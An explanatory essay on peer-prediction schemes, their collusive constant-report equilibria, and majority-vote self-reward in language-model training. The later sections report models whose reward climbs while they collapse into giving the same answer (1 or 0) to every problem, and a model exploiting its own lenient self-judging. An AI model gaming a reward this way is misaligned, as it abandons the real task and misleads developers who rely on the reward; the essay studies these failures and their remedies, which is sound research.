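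When Ben sees something that might be a cat, the probability that it is one is 0.40/0.75, or 53%, so he honestly says "cat". When Amanda sees a dog, she works out that Ben will call it a cat with probability 0.35/0.60, or 58%, so she says "cat" too. Since she then says "cat" for every photograph, Ben's best response is to do the same, even for a large dog that both of them recognise. They end up doing this without ever discussing a plan, even though most of the photographs show dogs.

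Frongillo and colleagues illustrate the drift towards uniform answers with graders who form a finely graded impression of an essay but may report only "high" or "low". In their example, each impression is the sum of the essay's quality and a personal error, both following a standard normal distribution. The designer announces that anything above 0.1 counts as high. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should report "high", but sees only a 48% chance that another grader is above the line. Graders just above the line therefore switch to "low", which in effect moves the line up to perhaps 0.13. Those just above the new line then have the same reason to switch, and eventually everybody reports "low". Only a line at exactly 0 would stay where it is.

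### A report as a bet on another report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, wanted to give people with unusual experiences an incentive to report them honestly. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of its users and a bad one 45%. A disappointed user will suspect that the product is bad, but still think the next user has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the designer pays for agreement, the disappointed user can expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied.

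In their solution, the designer uses each user's report to forecast another user's, then scores the forecast against what the other user actually reported. The score comes from a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when the forecast matches what they believe. One such rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

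If the disappointed user reports truthfully, the designer forecasts a 54% chance that the other user is satisfied, which is exactly what the first user believes. After a false report of satisfaction, the designer would forecast 71%. The expected scores are

$$0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 = -0.69 \quad \text{(honest)}$$

$$0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 = -0.75 \quad \text{(false)}$$

so honesty pays more. The designer can add a constant to make all payments positive without changing this comparison. Users don't have to calculate anything, but they have to trust that the designer does so correctly. The designer must also know the figures of 50%, 85% and 45%, and the users must agree with them. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 schemes, considers such assumptions unlikely to hold in most applications.

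Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a user whose reference rater is honest scores lower on average by lying. The calculation above assumed that the other user reports honestly. If everyone instead claims to be satisfied, each user is certain to score $\ln 0.71 = -0.34$, and a user who reported disappointment would score only $\ln 0.54 = -0.62$. Everyone claiming satisfaction is therefore also an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty, which averages $-0.63$. A third equilibrium, in which everyone reports disappointment, scores $-0.77$.

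Miller and colleagues acknowledged that raters could collude, and suggested funding each rater's payment from another rater's account. The payments then add up to zero, so the raters cannot all gain together. This removes the payoff advantage of a constant report, but a constant report is still an equilibrium. If forming an honest opinion takes effort, the raters can still save that effort by agreeing on a constant report.

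### Why comparing reports always leaves an uninformative equilibrium

Waggoner and Chen show that this problem affects practically every scheme that only compares reports, so it does not come from a poor choice of scoring rule. The argument has four steps.

1. The designer sees only the reports. Payments can depend on them, and on anything the designer knew beforehand, but not on the truth.
2. Suppose everyone except Ann ignores what they observed. Ann may be able to infer from her own observation what the others saw, but she can learn nothing from it about what they will report.
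3. Each report that Ann might make therefore has the same expected payment whatever she observed. If "good" is her best report after a good meal, it is also her best report after a bad one, so she loses nothing by ignoring the meal.
4. The same reasoning applies to every participant. To find an uninformative equilibrium, one can therefore forget about observations and look for a Nash equilibrium of the simpler game in which people just pick reports from the payment table. If the number of people and reports is finite, that game always has at least one, provided people may randomise.

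A designer can avoid this conclusion by checking some reports against ground truth, which makes the first step false. The third step assumes that Ann cares only about money and effort, so it doesn't apply to someone who dislikes lying.

The theorem is fairly weak. It does not imply that the uninformative equilibrium gives high rewards, or even that everyone in it gives the same answer, since people might choose their answers by tossing coins. A more specific result requires restricting the scheme.

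Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, consider two possible answers, 0 and 1, and a payment that depends on one other person's report. Write $\tau(r, r')$ for the payment to someone who reports $r$ when the other person reports $r'$. If $p$ is the probability that the other person reports 1, then reporting 1 instead of 0 changes the expected payment by

$$p\,[\tau(1,1) - \tau(0,1)] - (1-p)\,[\tau(0,0) - \tau(1,0)]$$

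For honesty to be a strict equilibrium, this must be positive for someone who observed 1 and negative for someone who observed 0. Observing 1 makes a person more confident that the other will report 1, so the expression has to rise with $p$. Because it is a straight line in $p$, it must still be positive at $p = 1$ and still be negative at $p = 0$. Hence

$$\tau(1,1) > \tau(0,1) \quad \text{and} \quad \tau(0,0) > \tau(1,0)$$

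The first inequality means that 1 is the best report when the other person always reports 1, and the second means the same for 0. So any payments that make honesty an equilibrium also make it an equilibrium for both people to always report 1, or for both to always report 0.

At least one of them also pays more than honesty. When two honest people disagree, each receives $\tau(1,0)$ or $\tau(0,1)$, which is less than they would have received by matching the other's report. Even if they always matched, their average payment could not exceed the larger of $\tau(1,1)$ and $\tau(0,0)$. Everyone can get that larger amount every time if they all always give the report that earns it. Honest people with noisy observations will sometimes disagree, so their average payment is always lower.

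Jurca and Faltings illustrate their payments with a plumber whose clients expect good work 75% of the time. If two clients both complain, each earns \$2.62. If both report good work, each earns \$1.54, and if their reports differ, they earn nothing. Matching complaints have to earn more because a disappointed client is less confident that the next client will agree. Honest clients earn about \$1.40 on average. If they all praised the plumber every time, each would earn \$1.54, and if they all complained every time, each would earn \$2.62, even though most of them were happy with the work.

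The result depends on using a single reference report. With at least four raters, the designer can pay most for agreeing with all but one of the others. In the plumber example, a complaint earns \$12.37 if exactly one of the other three clients is satisfied, and a favourable report earns \$6.29 if exactly two are. The designer also pays a tiny amount to anyone who contradicts a unanimous group, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to give the same report.

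This needs four raters because complaints must pay best at one number of favourable reports from the others, and favourable reports must pay best at a higher number. Neither number can be zero or the total number of other raters, or a unanimous group would be stable. With three other raters, the designer can use one and two, but with two other raters, the only number left is one. The general theorem still applies, and some uninformative equilibrium remains. For instance, three of the four people may always give one answer while the fourth always gives the other.

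A minority of raters can be enough to move everyone to a constant report. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, study how large a group must be before its members can gain by abandoning honesty together. In peer prediction, only groups above a threshold size can gain. One of their examples has 100 raters, two thirds of whom can expect to observe "high", and an honest rater earns 0.63 on average. If 28 raters agree beforehand to always report "high", each earns slightly more than that on average, but if only 27 agree, each earns slightly less. Once a third of a rater's peers always report "high", even an outsider who observed "low" does better by reporting "high".

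### Trick or treat

These arguments show that constant reports are stable and often well paid, but not that people will find them. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) was the first controlled test of which equilibrium people play under peer prediction. Its 1,988 players, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took part in 861 games.

The instructions used a Halloween story. A group of children visits one of two houses, A or B, with equal probability. Each child gets M&M's with probability 0.2 at house A and 0.7 at house B, and otherwise gets gummy bears. Each child sees only their own candy and doesn't know which house it is. A clown then asks every child which candy they received and pays them according to their claims. The instructions made clear that the clown could not check the claims and that players could claim either candy.

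In the first treatment, three players took part in each game, and the program picked one of the other two at random as each player's reference. These were the payments:

| | Other claims M&M's | Other claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You claim M&M's | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| You claim gummy bears | 0.30 | 1.20 |

To find the honest payoff, one needs the probability of each pair of candies. Two children both get M&M's with probability $0.5 \times 0.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.7^2 = 0.265$. Both get gummy bears with probability $0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.365$. The remaining 0.37 divides equally between the two mixed cases. If everyone is honest, a player expects

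$$0.265 \times 1.50 + 0.185 \times 0.10 + 0.185 \times 0.30 + 0.365 \times 1.20 = 0.91$$

Honesty is an equilibrium because a player whose partners are honest expects more from telling the truth than from lying. A player with M&M's thinks there is a 59% chance that an honest partner also has them, and expects 0.92 from telling the truth and 0.67 from lying. A player with gummy bears expects 0.90 from telling the truth and 0.57 from lying. But all three players earn more if they always give the same report, getting 1.50 each if they claim M&M's and 1.20 each if they claim gummy bears.

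The honest equilibrium is also fragile in such a small group, because if one player always claims M&M's, the others do best to do the same. Claiming M&M's is the better choice whenever the reference player will claim them with a probability above 48%. Suppose one of the other two players always claims M&M's and the other is honest. For a player holding gummy bears, the probability that the reference player will claim M&M's is then 67%, so the player should lie.

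Each group played 20 rounds, or 30 in one treatment, with the same members throughout. Players couldn't talk, but the screen showed a summary of earlier claims. Everyone received \$1 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average payment per round. Before starting, they completed an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz.

A player who has M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest, or may claim them every time, so a single round does not reveal the strategy. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each player follows one of a few unobserved strategies and occasionally switches. They described each strategy by two probabilities, that of claiming M&M's when holding M&M's and that of claiming them when holding gummy bears. Perfect honesty is (1, 0) and always claiming M&M's is (1, 1). In the first treatment, the fitted strategies included close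 matches to both, (0.99, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.99), although the researchers had specified neither in advance. A simpler method, which looked for unbroken runs of claims consistent with an equilibrium, gave almost identical results.

The share of games in the M&M's equilibrium rose from 8% at the start to about 46% by the end. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming M&M's during the game. Around 15% of players were honest throughout, but only about 5% of games ended in the honest equilibrium. More than 40% of games had not settled into any of these equilibria after 20 rounds.

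In their second treatment, Gao and colleagues paid 1.50 for any match and 0.10 for any mismatch. They hoped this would make the constant claims less attractive, because players would struggle to choose between two equally good ones. More players did start out honest, 32% compared with 16% in the first treatment. But 36% of games converged on always claiming gummy bears, and fewer than 4% on honesty. Gummy bears are slightly more common, with a probability of 55%, and some players said in the exit survey that they had coordinated on them for that reason.

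The third and fourth treatments used groups of four and the kind of payments Jurca and Faltings had proposed. In the third, unanimous claims were no longer an equilibrium, because anyone who made a different claim from the rest of the group could raise their payment from 0.80 to 0.90. In the fourth, unanimity remained an equilibrium but paid only 0.15.

| Treatment | Honest payoff | Payoff if all always make the same claim | Games ending in a unanimous equilibrium | Average payoff earned |
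|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | About 46% on M&M's | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80, not an equilibrium | None | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% | 0.57 |

The new payments deterred players from unanimity, but no game in either treatment reached the honest equilibrium. In the third treatment, fewer than 5% of games reached the three-to-one split. More than half the players followed a strategy close to random, perhaps because the table was too complicated for them to decide what to do. In the fourth, 26% of players ended up always claiming M&M's. The largest payment, 1.50, went to players who claimed M&M's when exactly two others did. Players in this treatment earned more than they would have by being honest, but they didn't settle into any of the simple equilibria.

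For comparison, 411 people played alone and were paid 0.90 per round whatever they claimed. Two thirds were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth is about as easy as playing strategically.

The contrast between 5% of games and two thirds of players exaggerates the harm, because a game counts as honest only if everyone in it is. If each player were independently honest with probability two thirds, all members would be honest in 30% of groups of three and 20% of groups of four. A fairer comparison is the share of individuals who were honest throughout, which was around 15% in the first treatment, 20% in the third and 16% in the fourth, still far below two thirds. But the players on flat pay also didn't see anyone else's claims, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the payments from the effect of watching other people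 lie.

### Would people behave this way outside the game?

The most common objection is that honesty took the players no effort, because they only had to report a candy that was already on the screen. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) raise this point in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, as does Lehmann, and Gao and colleagues concede it. In a real task, such as reading an essay or researching a forecast, people on flat pay have no financial reason to do the work, so flat pay would probably look worse than it did here.

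That weakens the case for flat pay more than it strengthens the case for peer prediction. If we subtract $c$ for the effort of looking, an honest player in the first treatment earns $0.91 - c$, while a player in a group that always claims M&M's still earns 1.50. Effort therefore makes the constant claim even more attractive. It favours peer prediction only where people fail to find the constant equilibrium, or where the designer has made that equilibrium pay less than honest work.

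Another objection is that the same people played together for 20 or more rounds, which gave them time to learn each other's habits. Gao and colleagues suggest reshuffling the groups after every round, and Lehmann notes that designers could avoid repeated contact in practice. Repetition surely helped the third of players who switched to M&M's during the first treatment. But it cannot explain why another third claimed M&M's from the first round, before they had seen anyone else's claims. They may simply have picked the largest number in the table.

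Kong and colleagues also point out that the players were told only the payoffs, not that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas someone running a real survey would want to encourage honest answers. Such encouragement seems to work. Lehmann reviews several experiments with the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. In most of them, the researchers just told participants that truthful answers would earn the most, without explaining the payments.

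In one of these, by Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec, people who faced a real choice gave 44% of their earnings to charity. Those who faced a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%, or 47% if they were told that honesty would maximise their reward. Lehmann cites a study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee that found a smaller effect. In that study, 40% voted for a donation when it was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the assurance about honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

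Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and argues that such studies mainly test whether people believe the assurance. Researchers could give the same assurance with any scheme, or with none. It may also be false, since honesty maximises a person's expected reward only if others are honest and the scheme's assumptions hold. In the first candy treatment, the assurance would have contradicted the payment table on the players' screens. People who discover that an assurance was false may trust the next one less.

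A few studies come closer to testing the payments themselves. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no assurance, but saw their score after each question about whether they recognised a name. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. But when Frank and colleagues added running scores to the assurance in a study of coin flips and dice rolls, the scores made little further difference.

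Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting experiment with 1,284 participants. Those paid for matching other people's forecasts were about as accurate as those paid for matching real outcomes, and more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. But the forecasts they had to match came from a separate team of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, whose own pay depended on real outcomes. The participants couldn't change those forecasts by coordinating, so the experiment didn't test the weakness that the candy players exploited.

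Lehmann's review calls the evidence for these schemes sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The candy experiment shows that bonuses of about a dollar per player can lead even strangers who cannot talk to each other to coordinate their reports instead of providing information, though it does not show that every group will end up giving the same report.

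The candy players also had only two possible answers, and Shnayder and colleagues noted that people find it harder to settle on the same answer when there are many. People can still coordinate with a long list of answers if one of them stands out. When the two candies paid equally well, the players didn't need to talk to settle on one, because everyone could work out which was more common.

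## Majority-vote rewards in language-model training

When developers reward a language model for matching its own most common answer, all the answers come from the same model. This makes uniform answers much easier to reach than they were for the candy players, who had to guess what strangers would claim.

Developers often train models to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning. A program checks each answer against a known correct one, and training makes rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Known answers are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest problems. A majority-vote reward instead treats the most common answer among the model's own samples as correct. The idea is that a model with some skill makes scattered mistakes, so an answer that many samples share is more likely to be right.

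### The algorithm

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version self-rewarded training. Each round has four steps.

1. Take a batch of problems (16 in their experiments) and have the model write 32 solutions to each. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. For each problem, find the most common final answer and treat it as the label.
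3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

The next round uses the updated model, so the labels can change as the model changes.

Suppose the model writes ten solutions to a problem. Six end in 12, two in 10, one in 9 and one in 24. The label is 12, and the average reward is 0.6. In step 4, Shafayat and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other nine solutions from each solution's reward. A solution that ends in 12 scores $1 - 5/9 = 4/9$, and any other solution scores $0 - 6/9 = -2/3$. Training therefore makes 12 more likely, whether or not it is correct.

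The average reward would be 1 if all ten solutions gave the correct answer, but also if all ten gave 1 as the answer, whatever the problem was. In both cases every solution's reward equals the average of the others, so all the scores are zero and training on this problem no longer changes the model.

### One model, many samples

One might object that this isn't a game, because an equilibrium involves separate agents who can each change their own strategy. Ten samples from one model share all their parameters, and no sample chooses anything or keeps its reward.

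The definition of a Nash equilibrium also covers *common-interest games*, in which all players receive the same payoff. We can treat each sample as a player and use the group's average reward as the payoff. If all ten samples answer 1, they receive the maximum payoff of 1. If one sample switched to 12, the payoff would fall to 0.9. Always answering 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is any other unanimous answer, including the correct one. Always answering 1 earns a higher reward than honest answers that sometimes disagree, but no more than answers that are always right.

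The objection does matter for how the players reach an equilibrium. People can get stuck in a bad equilibrium because nobody gains by moving first. Training changes all the samples at once, so it could escape a bad equilibrium, but here no joint change can improve on uniform answers, which already earn the maximum payoff. Shafayat and colleagues reach the same conclusion without game theory, noting that giving an identical response to every input is an optimal policy under this reward. Strangers paid to agree may fail to coordinate, whereas a single change to the parameters can move all of a model's samples to the same answer.

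### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems. MATH has 12,000 training problems, and DAPO has 17,398, mostly from a website where people train for competitions. The third set has 919 problems from past papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on other competition problems.

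At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each of the three sets. On MATH and AIME it matched training on the true answers, and on DAPO it reached 75% of that method's final performance. A model can make these gains without outside information if its most common answer is usually right. For example, a model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts can learn to solve it every time.

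On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while training on the true answers continued to improve the model. At the same point, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model's output diverged sharply from the original model's. By step 1,200, the model responded to each prompt with incoherent text and the final answer 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The first model deteriorated on MATH too when trained for more than two passes through the problems.

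In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with majority-vote rewards on questions from physics, chemistry and biology. Its accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, and it correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction $k\omega$, where $\omega$ is the wheel's speed, it correctly derived $\tau_0/k$. But it gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and received the full reward, because all the other samples also ended in 0.

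The reward depends only on the final answer, so it is the same whether the reasoning is sound or nonsense. In the science example, a reader could still have recovered the right answers from the reasoning, but after the collapse on DAPO, the outputs no longer contained any reasoning.

The outcome also depends on the model. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. These experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so they show that these effects are possible but not how quickly much stronger models would collapse.

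Other rewards that a model computes from its own output produce other kinds of empty behaviour. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One is the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual words or word parts, so short answers score higher, and training made the model's answers too short. Two others reward low average uncertainty about the next word. A model can achieve this by repeating itself, and training produced repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

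### One answer per problem, or one answer for all

People use "collapse" for two failures. A model may settle on its most common answer to each problem, even when that answer is wrong, or it may give the same answer to every problem.

In this example, a model attempts two problems. The correct answer to problem A is 12, which the model gives in 60% of its attempts. The correct answer to problem B is 7, but the model answers 8 in 60% of its attempts and 7 in only 30%. With large samples, the rewards and accuracies are as follows.

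| Behaviour | Answer to A | Answer to B | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 in 60% of samples | 8 in 60%, 7 in 30% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Settles on the most common answer to each | 12 | 8 | 1 | 50% |
| Always right | 12 | 7 | 1 | 100% |
| Same answer to both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Only the last row shows an uninformative strategy, and therefore a degenerate equilibrium. A model that settles on 12 and 8 will always get B wrong, but its answers still depend on the problem, and its accuracy has risen slightly.

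He and colleagues prove a theorem about settling on one answer per problem. Let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer, and let $\beta$ be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the label stays fixed and training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the new probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1 - p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 80%, 92% and then 97% in successive rounds. Actual updates raise the probability by only part of these amounts. As long as each update makes the most common answer more likely, and that answer stays the most common, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct.

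The researchers also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using a majority vote. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's top answer was correct.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "extinction window" for the period when only a minority of samples still give the correct answer and training is about to eliminate it. This can be hard to notice from overall statistics. Suppose four of ten samples agree on a wrong answer and the other six give different wrong answers. The majority vote correctly gives those six no reward, so 60% of the rewards are accurate, but every rewarded sample is wrong. In *TRUER* (2026), an audit of majority-vote training on MATH problems found that 82% of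 the reward errors late in training were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were correct answers that went unrewarded.

A model can settle on wrong answers without giving the same answer to everything. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong and trained it only on those. After 100 steps the majority-vote labels were wrong on all 32 problems, but the model still improved on other competition problems. Training had made it generally more confident, which helped where its most common answer was right.

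### Why training can end in the same answer everywhere

The reward alone does not explain why a model would give every problem the same answer. Suppose there are 30 problems and 1,000 possible answers to each. A model earns the full reward if it always repeats its own answer to a given problem, whatever that answer is. There are $1000^{30}$, or $10^{90}$, ways to do that, and only 1,000 of them use the same answer for every problem. If training led to one of these outcomes at random, it would almost never be a uniform one.

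The number of training problems seems to affect whether training collapses. He et al. trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They argue that a model can adjust to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set forces changes that affect everything it does. Shafayat et al. similarly found no collapse when they trained on a test set of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. The model soon gave the same answer to a problem almost every time, so it had little left to learn from.

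Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism based on shared parameters. Some changes to a model mostly affect one problem, while others, such as a general preference for a particular number, make the same answer more likely on every problem. When training uses 1,000 problems, the parameters specific to one problem receive a thousandth of the training signal, but the shared parameters receive signal from every problem.

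In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and each vote uses three samples. If $p$ is the probability of plus, the average push towards plus is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

There is no push at 50%, and little push when the model is almost certain. Suppose that half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus by the same amount. Their pushes on the shared parameters cancel. Now let random variation in the samples make plus slightly more likely on every problem:

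| Situation | Push from problems leaning to plus | Push from problems leaning to minus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.048 | −0.048 | 0 |
| Nudged to 62% and 42% | 0.057 | −0.039 | 0.009 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.072 | −0.072 | 0 |
| Nudged to 91% and 11% | 0.067 | −0.076 | −0.005 |

While the model's preferred answer has a probability below about 79%, a small shift towards plus creates a further push towards plus, so the shift grows. Above that probability, the push goes the other way and the shift shrinks.

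Training is therefore a race. Each problem gradually becomes more certain of its own answer, which protects it, while any shared bias grows in the meantime. Adding problems slows the first process, because each gets a smaller share of the training, but does not slow the second. Above a critical number of problems, the shared bias wins:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^{*}/F_0)}$$

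Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial nudge, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameters' effect, $F_0$ is the push at the model's starting confidence and $F^{*}$ is the largest possible push. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In one set of simulations, where the model initially gave its preferred answers 62% of the time, the critical number was about 536. Well above that number, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing. The critical number is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence, because Ding chose $\lambda$.

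Ding then tested the mechanism in a small neural network that compares the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. The ordinary network often collapsed, and more often when there were more training problems. In a modified version, swapping the two groups of digits always reversed the network's preference, so a shared change could not favour the same answer on every problem. This version never collapsed, but the collapse returned when Ding put a shared bias back in.

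That is good evidence that shared parameters can cause uniform answers, at least in a network with two possible outputs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, where shared preferences are far more varied and change during training. The theory explains why a single answer takes over, but not why that answer was 1 in one experiment and 0 in another. In language models, common short answers could plausibly take over, much as the more common candy gave players something to coordinate on.

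### When collapse comes, and whether one can predict it

He and colleagues varied the randomness of the samples, the number of samples, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. When they combined the choices that had kept training most stable, training still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

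He and colleagues propose using the timing of a model's collapse under majority voting as a test of the model. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The test used 1.19 billion units of text, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training of all seven models. As defined, the test requires correct answers to measure the reward's accuracy, although He and colleagues describe it as free of true labels.

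Ding tried to forecast collapse from measurements of the small network before majority-vote training began. The forecasts ranked the runs well by risk but underestimated the danger. They were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. One network looked entirely safe by the theory's main measure, yet collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, forecast which answer a model will settle on for each question. The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the most common answer at the start remains the most common. Hwang and colleagues show that this assumption often fails when two answers start out almost equally common. Each update relies on a few random samples, so the runner-up can take the lead by luck, and the reward then reinforces its lead.

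In the simplest case, where updates to one answer don't directly affect the others, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

$$\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two answers, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. In one of their simulations the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter as large would lower that to about 15%. Smaller steps average out more of the luck, which favours the initial leader whether it is right or wrong.

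The simple formula fails badly in real language models, where changing the probability of one answer also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured these effects before training and used them in a simulation. They tested the simulation's forecasts on multiple-choice questions with ten options, using three models from two families. The forecasts beat those of a statistical model, even though that model was fitted to the outcomes themselves. On all 1,792 questions where one option had reached 95%, the winner stayed the same for the rest of a 300-step run.

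Questions also affected each other when the model trained on them together. The initial leader won on 83% of questions when each had its own training run, but on 68% when the model trained on sets of 64, close to the forecast of 67%. Joint training also changed how often each letter won, and the forecasts closely matched these changes. This shows that questions can pull one another towards particular answers through shared parameters, which supports part of Ding's account in pretrained models. But the sets were small, the answers were single letters, and the training left out some common safeguards, including the penalty for moving away from the original model. The experiments do not show that the method could predict a uniform answer to thousands of open-ended problems.

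### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with their true answers. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests, so it reliably showed when to stop. Early stopping keeps most of the gains with little effort, but it needs some ground truth and leaves the reward unchanged. It also gives up the further progress that training on true answers would have made.

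A developer who has no correct answers to check against could instead count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated problems. This would catch a model that answers 1 to every problem, but not one that has settled on a different wrong answer to each.

Ding tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across the whole set of problems. This worked in the simple mathematical model and preserved accuracy. In the neural network, the bonus prevented the uniform answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave both answers about equally often, in a pattern unrelated to the task.

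He and colleagues describe a method called Co-Reward, which gives a solution one point for matching the most common answer to the original question and another for matching the most common answer to a rephrased version. This can help when a mistake depends on the wording. Suppose most samples answer 8 to the original and 7, the correct answer, to the rephrased version. Each answer then earns one point, so 8 no longer gets all the reward. A wrong answer that is still the most common after rephrasing earns both points, and so does answering 1 to everything. Co-Reward therefore reduces the reward for some wrong answers but leaves the degenerate equilibrium in place. It was not among the five rewards they trained with, so their results do not show how long it would delay collapse.

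Better ways of counting votes still cannot help once all samples agree on a wrong answer, because there is no correct minority left to recover. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the simple majority with a measure of consensus that can favour a correct minority over a larger wrong group. Across 42 combinations of models and tests, it improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting.

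Shafayat and colleagues went further by fixing the labels in advance. They had the original model vote once on every problem and used the stored results throughout training. A model that answers 1 to everything then earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. If those make up 2% of the problems, its average reward is 0.02. The trained model cannot change the labels, just as the forecasters in Karger's experiment could not change the superforecasts they had to match. Training was much more stable than with the ordinary method, and performance was comparable to that method's best. The model can still learn mistakes from wrong labels, and it cannot benefit from better votes later in training, though updating the labels seems to have brought little benefit in this experiment.

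Developers can also train on only some of the problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO, which they identified either from the true answers or from how strongly the original model's samples agreed. Neither version collapsed during three passes through the problems, and both performed about as well as training on the whole set with true answers. The easy third had about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 at which He and colleagues saw collapse with a smaller model. Having fewer problems therefore cannot fully explain the stability, which fits Ding's prediction that confident models resist a shared bias.

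But the reward quickly reached about 0.9, leaving little disagreement to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues expect that longer training could still cause a collapse. Selecting problems by agreement also excludes those the model could learn most from and keeps those on which it is confidently wrong. The forecasts of Hwang and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use the same information to choose which questions to label, using their few true labels on those whose outcome is still uncertain.

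Before majority-vote training, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on about 43,500 mathematical problems with full reasoning written out. The model then improved under majority voting, and improved more if it had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. Since the researchers kept only examples with correct final answers, this remedy still needs ground truth, but at an earlier stage.

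He and colleagues expect more from rewards based on checking. They used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The model judged its own solutions, and training on these judgements worked much better than rewarding confidence. The reward became less accurate at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own lenient judging, but its accuracy then recovered. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two ways of asking for the judgement.

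He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model being trained still judges the answers. A program that does the arithmetic would be safer, because a model that gave the same expression every time would earn a reward only on puzzles where that expression used the right numbers and reached the target.

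## Top marks for everyone, bottom marks for rivals

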